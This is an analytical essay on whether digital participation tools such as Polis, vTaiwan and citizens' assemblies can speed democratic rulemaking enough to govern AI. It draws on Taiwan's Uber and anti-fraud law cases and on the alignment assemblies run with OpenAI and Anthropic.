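# The Case That Digital Participation Can Make Democracy Fast Enough to Govern AI

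## The argument that democracy can keep pace with AI

Digital participation is the use of software to collect many people's views on a public decision, sort them, and pass them to whoever decides. Governments use it for petitions, city budgets and consultations on new rules. Some of its advocates now claim that, with good enough tools, democracies could decide quickly enough to govern artificial intelligence, rather than having to leave the job to experts or to the companies that build it.

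The worry that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it is older than today's AI. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) called this the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a legal scholar, and his co-editors had in mind biotechnology, nanotechnology and autonomous robots. They saw science speeding up while legal and ethical oversight was slowing down.

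Audrey Tang, a programmer who joined Taiwan's cabinet in 2016 and became its first digital minister, is the best-known advocate of a participatory answer to the pacing problem. Tang and the economist E. Glen Weyl wrote the 2024 book *Plurality*, named after their term for technology that supports cooperation across social differences. TIME reported that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, to work out how ordinary people can have a say in building technologies like AI. CIP says it exists because frontier AI is "advancing faster than our ability to govern" it.

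### Where the time goes

Response time here means the period from when a problem appears to when a rule addressing it is enforced. It has five stages. First, someone with authority has to put the problem on the agenda. Officials then have to listen to the people affected to find out what they know and want. The remaining stages are drafting the rule, enactment by a legislature or agency, and enforcement, without which the rule changes nothing.

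Participation software mainly speeds up listening, which limits how much it can shorten the total time needed to make a rule. If, hypothetically, a rule took 24 months and listening took four of them, software that made listening instantaneous would still leave 20 months.

Tang answers that the stages depend on each other. In a 2025 interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, *doing DOGE right (ft. audrey tang)*, Tang described opening all regulatory changes in Taiwan to 60 days of public comment, up from the usual 7 or 14. The longer comment period was supposed to save time later, because people who had already argued over a plan and seen it change would be less likely to fight the final version. If that is right, the 20 months in the example also shrink. But this is a causal claim about politics, and the speed of the software is not evidence for it.

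It is harder for the public to help set the agenda. In an April 2025 conversation in the public speech archive SayIt (2025), Tang said that career officials treat chronic problems as their own territory and consider "lay governance" only when an emerging situation demands a faster response than their usual cycles allow. They also need what Tang calls "air cover", political protection for those who try something new. Taiwan's national platform makes it somewhat easier for the public to raise an issue because, as Tang told Sun, anyone who gathers 5,000 digital signatures can start a conversation there.

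In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supplied a usable figure for how fast democracy would need to be to govern AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The forecaster Eli Lifland reproduces the key passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

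The wait Amodei describes is a fair measure of how fast public consultation would need to be, though he did not intend it as a timetable for that. During the wait, a society could act on a new model before that model speeds up work on its successor. Few legislatures pass a contested statute in 90 days, but they might not need to if a standing law already settled who decides and by what test. Only the public consultation and the decision would then have to fit within the wait. Even so, a comment period as long as the one Tang introduced would take up all of a 60-day wait.

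### The argument in *Plurality*

Weyl and Tang's case, pieced together from two chapters of the book, runs like this:

1. Democracies are falling behind the technologies they have to govern.
2. Their methods of obtaining consent are about a century old, and this is a large part of the reason.
3. The two futures most often on offer, rule by AI and its controllers and rule by markets, are choices. Nothing about technology makes them necessary.
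4. Better tools can loosen the trade-off between the diversity of a conversation and its efficiency.

Democracies should therefore invest in those tools, and can expect to govern technology better and sooner if they do.

The evidence that democracies lag is broad but indirect. In *Plurality*'s *A Widening Gulf*, Weyl and Tang point to copyright law that cannot value the data inside large AI models, and to privacy rules that have not kept up with the spread of information. Public spending on research has fallen as a share of national income in most developed democracies. In the United Nations' 2022 index of electronic government, the United Arab Emirates ranked 13th and Saudi Arabia 31st, ahead of Canada at 32nd and Italy at 37th. These figures measure investment and online services, not how long a democracy takes to make a rule or whether an autocracy makes good ones faster. Weyl and Tang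 acknowledge that they set out to accept widely held complaints even when these are "imperfectly supported by the available evidence."

Their argument about consent is stronger. Citizens of nearly all democracies vote for major offices once every several years, under rules and with technologies that have hardly changed in a century. Tang has since described democracy as a "low-bandwidth technology", telling the AI Now Institute, a research group, in 2026 that voting yields "a very thin stream of data". For example, a voter who picks one of four candidates sends two bits of information, and may not send any more for four years.

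But bandwidth, which is how much a channel carries, is different from latency, which is how long a message takes to arrive and get an answer. A weekly yes-or-no referendum would be quick but carry little information, whereas a royal commission that reads ten thousand letters takes in far more but is slow. Old voting methods explain why governments know little about what citizens want between elections, but it would take further argument to show that they also explain why a bill spends two years in committee.

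Weyl and Tang take their names for the rival futures from the computer game *Civilization VI*, where players choose among "Synthetic Technocracy", "Corporate Libertarianism" and "Digital Democracy". Technocracy ordinarily means rule by technical experts, but the book also uses it for a future in which AI makes goods abundant, a small group controls the AI, and the state redistributes some of the proceeds. Libertarianism is the hope that cryptography and unfettered markets will replace collective politics. Weyl and Tang use history to argue that neither is inevitable. Democratic governments funded the early internet and work that laid foundations for the personal computer, both of which extended what people could do together, but later withdrew their support. Sam Altman and Elon Musk say they sought government funding for OpenAI before turning to private money.

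So the path did depend on decisions, but the same chapter gives a reason to doubt that a single democracy can now decide differently. Countries with large pools of data and capital pull ahead in the "AI race", which puts pressure on all the others to permit the same concentration. Democracies may therefore need to act together to choose a different path.

The fourth step is the most original. In *Plurality*'s *Augmented Deliberation*, Weyl and Tang describe a dilemma: including people with very different outlooks makes a discussion long and expensive, but keeping it short leaves some of them out. They attribute this to broadcasting having become cheap while listening to large numbers of people has not. A minister can address millions but cannot read what millions write back. Broad listening, a term Weyl and Tang credit to the AI researcher Andrew Trask, means closing that gap with software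 that lets decision-makers take in the views of very many people.

In systems like Polis, the open-source program that Taiwan has used, people submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups voters by their patterns of agreement, then shows which statements typify each group and which win support across groups. Language models can also condense free text. Tang told Sun that reading tens of thousands of contributions used to take a great deal of staff time, and that models can now draw out the themes with footnotes to the individual statements. The software reduces how much people have to read, but it saves much less of the time participants need to think.

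In an undated conversation on SayIt, Tang said that advocates in Japan pair broad listening with "agile governance", that AI "sense-making" is now faster than parliamentary debate, and that the result is a "higher bandwidth, lower latency democracy". The comparison is loose because sense-making is part of the listening stage and parliamentary debate is part of enactment, so faster sense-making doesn't remove the need for debate.

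The book is more cautious than the slogan. In *Augmented Deliberation*, Weyl and Tang write that "talk takes time", even in the sophisticated forms they propose, and that many decisions cannot wait for deliberation to finish. Bridging great social distance generally slows it further. For timely decisions they turn to other methods, including voting and administration. They add that some ways of speeding up a conversation, such as letting language models carry out part of it on people's behalf, make it harder to see how inputs became outputs, and so harder for the public to accept the result as legitimate. The four premises therefore support a weaker conclusion than advocates sometimes draw. Broad listening can inform fast decisions, but the speed has to come partly from institutions that are not deliberative.

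### CIP's trilemma

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) reaches a similar conclusion from a different diagnosis. Its 2023 founding white paper describes a "transformative technology trilemma" among progress, participation and safety, with three ways to fail: "capitalist acceleration" sacrifices safety for progress, "authoritarian technocracy" sacrifices participation for safety, and "shared stagnation" sacrifices progress for participation. In *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, Siddarth attributes these failures to market-minded builders, risk-averse technocrats and participation-centred democrats, and argues that all three wrongly assume the trade-offs are fixed.

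CIP has not been wholly consistent about whether technocrats gain safety or progress by sacrificing participation. In the PDF of the *CIP Whitepaper*, they gain progress while keeping basic safety. The difference matters for the speed argument because advocates of participation have to show that it isn't slow if the gain is progress, but that it isn't dangerous if the gain is safety.

The trilemma adds to *Plurality* an admission that participation has had a downside. Shared stagnation is the failure of the participatory camp, to which CIP itself belongs. As a way out, CIP proposes research and development on "value elicitation" (finding and combining the conflicting values of overlapping groups) and on rebuilding technology institutions so that they act on those values. The trilemma is a hypothesis about present institutions, and it doesn't show that any design delivers all three goods together,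 however desirable they are.

### Tang's position in 2026

By 2026 Tang had broadened the argument that democracy should speed up. In a September interview for a Japanese news programme, recorded in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang called the growth of AI capabilities good in itself and said the question was whether society could keep pace in checking for damage. Tang's view was that it currently can't. Lawmakers had well over a decade to adjust to social media, whereas AI tools change month by month, and each use, such as writing code or persuading people, needs its own kind of check.

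Tang thinks translation and other uses of AI known to be safe should keep accelerating. Tang compares the term "AI" to "means of transport", which covers both bicycles and rockets. Tang wants computing power redirected from systems "even further beyond our understanding than rockets" to the safe areas. Tang also wants developers to train models for particular purposes, because people know how to check a protein-folding AI but not one that does everything. A heading in SayIt's *2026-08-29 Platform Originals* (2026), the transcript of a talk, states the rule as experimenting freely where mistakes can be undone, and strengthening testing, accountability and institutional constraint where they can't.

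Taking computing power away from the least understood systems slows their development, whatever the policy is called. The 2026 position therefore combines faster checking with slower development at the frontier. Without the slowdown, checking would have to catch up with development that keeps getting further ahead.

Tang's comments on the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" are less clear. At a Tokyo workshop, in remarks published on SayIt, Tang quoted the letter's request that the US government support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Tang read this as a call to stop training AI systems "as slaves" and to think of them as "agents of love". That reading reflects Tang's philosophy of care rather than the quoted sentence, which is only about the means to control the speed of development.

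Slowing AI down by redirecting computing power needs a rule that binds companies, and that rule has to pass through the same five stages, so democracy would need time to make the very decision meant to give it more time. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the leading companies and national governments. In another SayIt conversation, Tang describes an assembly as a poll of groups instead of individuals, a "group selfie" that produces ideas people can live with, and says a government can easily convene one when a new harm appears. Assemblies appeal partly because ordinary polls give only broad indications of how people would judge competing proposals, as the legal writer Kevin Frazier observed when introducing *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*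 (2026), an October interview with Tang.

A waiting period would also add only a modest amount of time. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate a delay of about four months for superintelligence, because research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use. Both estimates come from AI Futures Project models, so their agreement is weak confirmation. If they are roughly right, a waiting period would give each consultation time to take place but do little to close the overall gap between the pace of democracy and that of AI.

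Slow public consultation isn't clearly what delays AI rules in every country. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. Using software to learn what the public thinks won't make a government produce a rule sooner if it doesn't want one.

### Objections of principle

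The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that wider participation is what AI policy lacks. In "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023), he argues that it duplicates existing governance, uses up time and money in ways that create new injustices, and leaves the public open to moral oversights. He would rather make the agencies and executives that already make collective decisions more democratic. Weyl and Tang's contrast between digital democracy and rule by experts does not address this position, because he is not defending technocracy in the sense they attack.

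Advocates can reply that the public and experts should divide the work. CIP separates eliciting values from the institutions that carry them out, and Xiyue (2026) likewise argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that AI governance combines several tasks, only some of which suit an assembly. Amodei's proposal to let the government block models that pose an "unacceptable risk to the public" shows where the line might fall. Engineers can estimate the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, but their training doesn't equip them to decide what chance is acceptable. The public has a claim to settle that in advance.

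Tang also replies that central expertise doesn't scale. "Centralized oversight is a bottleneck", Tang told the AI Now Institute, arguing that cooperatives and advocacy groups should serve as auditors and as red teamers, who attack a system to find its faults. This works best for harms that people meet in daily life. Tang said in the same interview that Taiwan talks about organised fraud and not about future extinction risk. The 60-to-90-day yardstick concerns dangers that arise inside companies before the public has encountered the model. For these dangers, Himmelreich's emphasis on capable agencies looks right, with public participation setting the thresholds that the agencies apply.

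Other critics support participation but distrust rushing it. The political theorist William Scheuerman argued in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) that liberal democracy relies on legislatures that deliberate slowly, and that a faster society shifts power toward the executive, which can act fastest. On this view, speeding up public debate to match AI would keep the form of deliberation but lose its value, since people need time to learn and change their minds.

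The best answer is that software can run many conversations at once, so the process can be quick without rushing anyone. Ten thousand people can each spend three hours on a question in the same week, and a model can summarize the results overnight. Tang's 60-day comment period supports this, since it gave people more time than they had before. Tang also told the Tokyo workshop that, to guard against rash majorities, a government should commit in advance to refusing certain things, such as censoring everything online, even if a popular vote demands them.

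Scheuerman is still partly right. Some of the value of deliberation comes from what happens between meetings, when journalists investigate and opponents organise, and that takes weeks however many people can talk at once. Weyl and Tang concede this when they remark that bridging social distance slows things down. A short process is easiest to defend where people's views are already fairly settled and the task is to discover them.

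The last objection is that critics of technocracy are open to the same charge. "Innovating Public Participation Methods" (2016), by Jan-Peter Voß and Nina Amelung, traces four decades of citizen panels and finds that a movement against technocracy produced its own specialists, who sought scientific control over political procedure. Alfred Moore's "Following from the Front" (2012) examines a related tension in the role of the facilitator, who is supposed to serve a discussion but also shapes it. Software adds to these powers, because someone has to write the opening question, decide how to group the voters and pick the model that summarises their views. In the essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam also warn that online platforms can generate engagement without giving people any real say unless institutions commit to acting on it.

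Advocates answer that every democratic procedure has designers, including those who draw electoral districts, and that open-source code at least lets outsiders inspect the design. This reply is fair for a vote-counting method as simple as grouping people by their answers, but weaker for language models, which promise the largest gain in speed and whose designers are the hardest to hold to account. Weyl and Tang acknowledge in *Augmented Deliberation* that people can audit more capable models only to a limited extent in practice, and that models can follow instructions so blindly that they censor some perspectives. They want voting and administrative rules to act as checks on machine-assisted deliberation for a long time.

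## What Taiwan's record shows about speed

Taiwan is the advocates' main example because its government has tried these tools on real laws for more than a decade. In spring 2014, students and other demonstrators in the Sunflower Movement occupied the legislature to stop a trade agreement with China from passing without a proper review. Civic hackers from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a network that builds better versions of government websites, broadcast and documented the occupation. According to Weyl and Tang's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, in *Plurality*, the hackers' work impressed the cabinet member Jaclyn Tsai, who recruited Tang as a "reverse mentor" and began going to g0v meetings. g0v volunteers then built vTaiwan, a consultation process mainly for technology law.

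vTaiwan has four stages. In the proposal stage, participants identify an issue and explain it to the public. The opinion stage gathers views online, often with Polis. In the reflection stage, officials, companies and other interested parties meet face to face while everyone else can watch a livestream. Legislation comes last, and it is the only stage that volunteers can't carry out themselves.

### How Polis finds agreement

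Participants in Polis vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements, one at a time, but can't reply to them. Polis's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain that leaving out reply threads makes it harder for anyone to drag the conversation off topic. The software then works in four steps:

1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, entering 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Where someone hasn't seen a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven.
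2. It reduces the table to two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which participants differ most. Each person becomes a point on a flat map, close to people who vote in similar ways.
3. It sorts the points into clusters, trying every number of groups from two to five and keeping the number that separates them most clearly.
4. It gives each statement a score for group-informed consensus, which Small and colleagues call "group-aware consensus".

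The software calculates (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2) for each group, counting passes as votes, and multiplies the results to get the score. The added 1 and 2 start every statement at one half in each group, so one or two early votes can't push that value to 0 or 1.

Suppose a group of 300 people and a group of 100 vote on two statements. In the large group 290 people agree with the first statement, and in the small group 10 do, which is 75% of all voters. Polis gives it a score of 291/302 × 11/102, or about 0.10. The second statement gets agreement from 200 people in the large group and 70 in the small one, only 67.5% of all voters, but it scores 201/302 × 71/102, or about 0.46. An ordinary poll would rank the first statement higher, whereas Polis ranks the second far above it.

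The scores are only comparable within a single conversation. A statement with 75% support in every group scores about 0.56 if there are two groups and 0.24 if there are five. Polis measures agreement, not importance, and Small and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks priorities poorly. The software always sorts participants into at least two groups, so it always reports a division, however mild.

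### The Uber case

vTaiwan's best-known case concerned UberX, a service in which people drove passengers in their own cars without a taxi licence. In the summer of 2015, g0v ran a four-week Polis survey on how to regulate it, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public*, count 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 comments. The software found one group for Uber and one against, but both wanted liability insurance, fair regulation and better taxis. Moats and Tseng think it exaggerated the split. On the map, participants form a single spectrum with two poles, and many comments are more nuanced than either camp.

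The transcript of the stakeholder meeting on 27 August 2015 (archive.tw, 2015) shows that the survey had left much unresolved. Tang presented the results and said that some of the six joint recommendations contradicted each other. The transport ministry's representative called Uber's cars "high-grade unmetered illegal taxis" and denied that Taiwan's law had fallen behind, pointing out that the cities already had too many taxis and that their drivers were poorly paid. Still, Shareable reported that Uber made concessions, agreeing to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register, and to review its insurance with the ministry.

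The process then slowed, and the government did not accept the points of consensus until 23 May 2016, 270 days after the meeting. New rules planned for that July would let taxis be colours other than yellow and allow high-end app-based services that didn't undercut existing fares. Fines on Uber drivers kept rising. In November 2016 the ruling party's legislators proposed increasing the penalty from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, and the highway authority asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. Uber protested in an open letter to President Tsai Ing-wen, *致台灣總統蔡英文的公開信* (2016). Toh's *Uber Says Taiwan Should Let the People Decide Whether It Can Stay* (2016) reported that the company was asking the president to let the people decide, more than a year after a consultation designed to find out what they wanted.

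Uber later worked through licensed rental-car companies. On 21 February 2019 the ministry proposed changing the rental-car rules as well and opened a 60-day consultation. In *Service Continues*, Uber complained that drivers, rental firms, consumers and platforms had been left out of the discussions. Uber had an obvious interest in saying so, but the complaint shows that the 2015 consensus had not ended the dispute.

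According to Tang, Uber is now a registered taxi fleet that never undercuts the meter, while ordinary taxis may use surge pricing. That is close to what participants agreed on in 2015. The survey and the meeting seem to have found the outline of a settlement within weeks. Even instant consultation would have saved only about a month, because it took more than three years to get a determined company and a sceptical ministry to accept a settlement.

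Some cases moved faster, including a law on closely held companies, which have few shareholders. According to slides on Speaker Deck, the first discussion was on 1 February, public consultation followed on 12 March, and a draft act went to the legislature on 1 May. Start-ups wanted the change, and it probably helped that no established industry stood to lose as taxi firms did.

### How often consultation led to action

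Weyl and Tang write, without citing a source, that vTaiwan held detailed deliberations on 28 issues and that 80% of them led to legislative action. vTaiwan's own website, last updated in December 2023, says that 80% of "more than 28 cases" led to "some decisive government action". That is a looser test than legislative action, since a ministry can act decisively by issuing guidelines or dropping a plan. Neither version explains who judged the cases or which ones met the test. The 80% figure is also approximate, because 80% of 28 is 22.4.

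Even a complete list would not show whether the government would have acted anyway. A success rate without dates is also little use for judging speed, because a law passed five years after the consultation counts the same as one passed five months after it.

The figure of "about 200,000 users" at vTaiwan's peak has a similar problem, because Weyl and Tang don't define a user. The term can hardly mean people who deliberated, since fewer than 1% of that number took part in the Uber survey. It could mean website accounts or mailing-list addresses. Counts can vary widely even for a single event. Tang put attendance at the Uber meeting at 1,875, but the livestream had "almost a hundred" viewers when the meeting began.

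Participation in vTaiwan fell after Covid-19 interrupted face-to-face meetings. Weyl and Tang also blame its heavy demands on volunteers, its narrow focus and the fact that the government had no duty to respond. Critics call vTaiwan a "tiger without teeth" because a ministry could ignore any result it disliked. Volunteers have little reason to give up their evenings for such a process.

Advocates reply by pointing to Join, the official platform, where officials must respond to a proposal once it has enough support. Weyl and Tang report that roughly half the population has used Join and that it averages 11,000 visitors a day. Its topics go well beyond technology and include what time high schools should start. The duty to respond helps put issues on the agenda, because a ministry can't stay silent about one it would rather avoid. But an official can fulfil that duty by explaining why nothing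 will change, so Join does not guarantee that anyone will draft a rule, let alone quickly.

### The 2024 assembly and the anti-fraud law

Advocates have a stronger example from 2024. In March, the Ministry of Digital Affairs, which Tang then led, held an online citizens' assembly on AI, and by the end of July Taiwan had a new law against fraud. Tang describes this as going "from broad listening to law in two months".

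The official results are in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. The ministry, which had joined CIP's alignment assemblies the year before, texted 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate below 1%. The organisers selected people from these respondents to match the population by gender, age and region, and also recruited some digital professionals directly. On the afternoon of 23 March, 447 people met in 44 online groups, where software managed the speaking turns, and then asked experts questions.

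The sample was less representative in other ways. About 88% of participants had at least a college degree. The organisers wanted about 54% of participants to be people who needed a computer or the internet at work, in line with the national workforce, but 92.7% were.

The assembly took an afternoon, but ten weeks passed between 6 February, when an expert committee met to discuss the reading materials, and 17 April, when Tang presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ten weeks is too long for a 60-day wait between AI models, and would leave little time to decide anything within the 90-day wait that Amodei proposes.

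Deliberation changed opinion more on some questions than on others. Support for heavy fines on platforms that misuse AI was about 90% beforehand and 85.5% afterward, so a simple poll would have given much the same answer. But support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points, to 55.6%. A government relying on a quick poll would have thought the public far more supportive of disclosure than it was after an afternoon's discussion.

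The results also left the government a lot of discretion. About 86% agreed that government should bear primary responsibility for information integrity, and about 85% agreed that platforms should, so *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) could report the same event as showing 85% support for stronger self-regulation. Tang has said that more than 85% agreed and that the other 15% could "live with it". The survey didn't measure whether people could live with a proposal, only whether they supported it, opposed it or were neutral.

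It is harder to establish what the law took from the assembly, because work on it had started long before:

- On 9 March 2023, financial regulators met Google and Meta to discuss scam advertisements, as the Taipei Times (2023) reported.
- On 13 April 2023, the cabinet approved a draft that would require platforms to name investment advertisers, and make them jointly liable to fraud victims if they knowingly left illegal advertisements up. The law firm Lee and Li summarised it in *Executive Yuan passed draft amendments to "Three Anti-Scam Laws"*.
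- By October 2023, platforms had 24 hours after a police notice to remove a suspected investment scam or face a fine, according to the Taipei Times (2023).
- On 21 March 2024, two days before the assembly, the interior ministry said it was drafting a special anti-fraud law and would send it to the legislature in late April, the Taipei Times (2024) reported.

Tang also credits the assembly with an amendment to the Electronic Signatures Act, which the legislature passed on 30 April 2024. But on 7 March, Tang was already asking legislators to pass it quickly.

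Tang says of the two laws that "we translated those ideas into law". The ministry claimed less in its report on the assembly, writing only that the event would "correspond to" the cabinet's draft anti-fraud act. The clause closest to the assembly's results requires advertisements to disclose deepfaked images of people; almost 90% of participants wanted labels on AI-generated content. Tang has also recalled participants discussing liability for investment scams and slowing connections to TikTok. They may have discussed these ideas in their small groups, but neither is among the proposals for which the ministry published levels of support. According to the transcript, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang asked the companies in April to label AI content and its sources, suspend persistent deceivers, and watermark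 generated images and video. None of these three requests mentioned liability.

The assembly may still have made the law easier to pass by showing legislators that the public would support heavy fines, which would fit Tang's argument that good listening shortens the later stages. But legislators already had good reasons to hurry. Two weeks before the assembly, an opposition member had attacked Tang's ministry because fraud cases had risen about 30% in a year.

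The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act took effect on 31 July 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*. That was 130 days after the assembly and almost 17 months after the regulators met with Google and Meta. Both are respectable times for a national law, but only the 130 days come near Amodei's 60 to 90 days, and they exclude most of the preparation.

### Whether scam advertising fell

Tang says deepfake impersonation scams fell by more than 94% in 2025 and calls the problem "close to solved". The ministry gave Reuters a matching figure, a 94% fall in identity impersonation, and also reported a 96% fall in investment scam advertisements (Carrier Management, 2025). In June 2025 the ministry reported that its own AI scans showed fake celebrity advertisements falling from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000 (Taipei Times, 2025). That comparison starts before the Act,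 so the fall includes whatever the scanning and takedown requests achieved without it.

The best outside evidence comes from Meta's internal documents, which Reuters obtained. In Meta's tests, verifying advertisers' identities immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29% in markets that required it, including Taiwan. The tests isolated one measure, while the ministry counted the effect of everything it had done, so the two figures are compatible, but the lower one is a reason not to credit the whole 94% to the verification rule. The rules do seem to work, since a reporter who tried to buy scam advertisements on Meta for an investigation in the Taipei Times (2025) found that they prevented him or her from targeting Taiwan and Singapore. But some of the harm moved elsewhere, because Meta's systems showed the advertisements that Taiwan had blocked to people in other countries.

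The same documents show that after Taiwan passed its 2023 law on financial advertisements, Meta asked for more time to comply. Regulators agreed, but Meta's efforts over the following months didn't satisfy them. In 2024 they demanded that it verify all advertisers and, according to Meta staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply before the deadline. Meta could have introduced verification in any country in under six weeks. The delay came from enactment and enforcement, because Meta had not faced a penalty large enough to make it act. If the assembly did speed things up, it most likely did so by giving officials the confidence to threaten that penalty.

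### Taiwan's AI Basic Act

Advocates picked the Uber case and the 2024 assembly as showcases. These examples show that ordinary people can find common ground within weeks and that a government will sometimes act on it soon afterwards, but not how often that happens or whether participation was the cause. Singapore also made Meta verify advertisers, without an assembly like Taiwan's. Because advocates had every reason to choose their fastest cases, the disappointments are stronger evidence than the successes.

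The AI Basic Act is a useful comparison because it deals with AI directly and isn't one of the success stories advocates usually cite. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council was already working on it in December 2023, when vTaiwan said it expected to take up the law the following year. The council published a draft in July 2024, and the legislature passed the Act 17 months later, in December 2025. That is nearly six times as long as Amodei's 90-day wait. It is unclear whether public deliberation changed the text. The Act also mostly states principles and leaves detailed rules to ministries, so getting from the problem to an enforced rule will take even longer.

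## Alignment assemblies and what AI companies did with them

An AI company can change how its model behaves each time it trains a new version, without waiting for a legislature as Taiwan's ministries had to. Public input that goes straight to the company might therefore skip the stages that took longest in Taiwan. CIP tried this in 2023 through alignment assemblies, which gather public views on how AI should behave or be governed and deliver them to a body that can act on them.

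The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists five pilots for that year:

- Participants from the White House's Summit for Democracy considered how generative AI would affect democracy.
- With OpenAI, CIP asked which risks from language models the American public most wanted to measure and reduce.
- With Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, it asked how government policy should respond to generative AI.
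- With Anthropic, it asked what principles an AI should follow.
- With Creative Commons, the foundation behind a widely used set of copyright licences, it asked how the foundation should respond when developers train AI on licensed work.

The Taiwanese pilot adapted vTaiwan's process to questions such as copyright, compensation and bias. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) expected the results to structure a government event called the Ideathon and to enter policy over the following year, but its list gives no sample size, duration or resulting policy. In *2024*, its review of that year, CIP says the ministry developed the method further in the March 2024 assembly that preceded the anti-fraud law. The two pilots with AI companies are much better documented.

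### The risk exercise with OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would attend a roundtable and consider and respond to the results without being bound by them. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, 1,000 demographically representative Americans took part over two weeks in June 2023. They used All Our Ideas, a survey tool in which people rank statements and add their own. Each statement completed the sentence "When it comes to making AI safe for the public...".

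The top-ranked statement was about avoiding overreliance on systems that nobody fully understands. Participants ranked oversight and good governance above any single risk, and ranked worries about overbearing regulation last. The wording partly explains that last result, because a sentence about making AI safe leads people to list protections. The answers can't show how much usefulness or progress participants would give up for those protections.

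Six participants then discussed their concerns with OpenAI, and CIP drew up six recommendations, including tests for overreliance and closer monitoring of models after release. CIP's first finding was that people want regulation, but it didn't recommend any, understandably, since the report was addressed to a company, which can't pass laws. OpenAI replied that it would explore public input and pursue research in line with the recommendations, but Democracy Technologies noted that it outlined no specific steps. No identifiable decision followed from the two-week consultation.

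### How a thousand Americans wrote a constitution

Anthropic offered something more concrete, because its training method, Constitutional AI, starts from a written list of principles. For each prompt in a database, a grader model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. Those choices train a preference model, which rewards the chatbot for answers that fit the principles. The public could therefore steer the model by writing the principles.

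*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but could not balance the sample by race. The organisers screened out people without some familiarity with generative AI, because such people had written off-topic statements in trial runs. Huang and colleagues doubt that this biased the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screening questions, which Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* prints in full, required more than having heard of ChatGPT. People qualified if they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months, so the sample consisted of Americans who were already paying attention to it.

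They voted in Polis, the software vTaiwan used. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, seven of which drew directly on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one of their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, fewer than 40 each on average, so many must have stopped soon after reaching the minimum. They did not hear from experts or debate one another. The word "assembly" overstates what took place, and Democracy Technologies points out that the 2023 pilots fell short of the usual standards for citizens' assemblies.

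The researchers made a series of decisions to turn the votes into a constitution. CIP's moderators first cut the 1,127 statements to 275. Most of their criteria were uncontroversial, such as removing duplicates and nonsense. But they also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", reasoning that a principle can't give a model that ability. They removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI as well, so participants could say how a chatbot should answer but not who should have access to it.

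The researchers then ranked the statements by group-informed consensus, a score that rewards agreement in every opinion group. Polis had found two groups, one of 708 people and one of 386. To choose a cut-off, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. This put the threshold at 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in each group. They matched the number of ideas because they didn't know whether training would work with a constitution of a very different length. But this made the agreement a principle needed depend on how long Anthropic's constitution happened to be.

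Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic admits it is unsure about the merging, because keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better. The finished document had 75 principles and the company's own had 58, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023).

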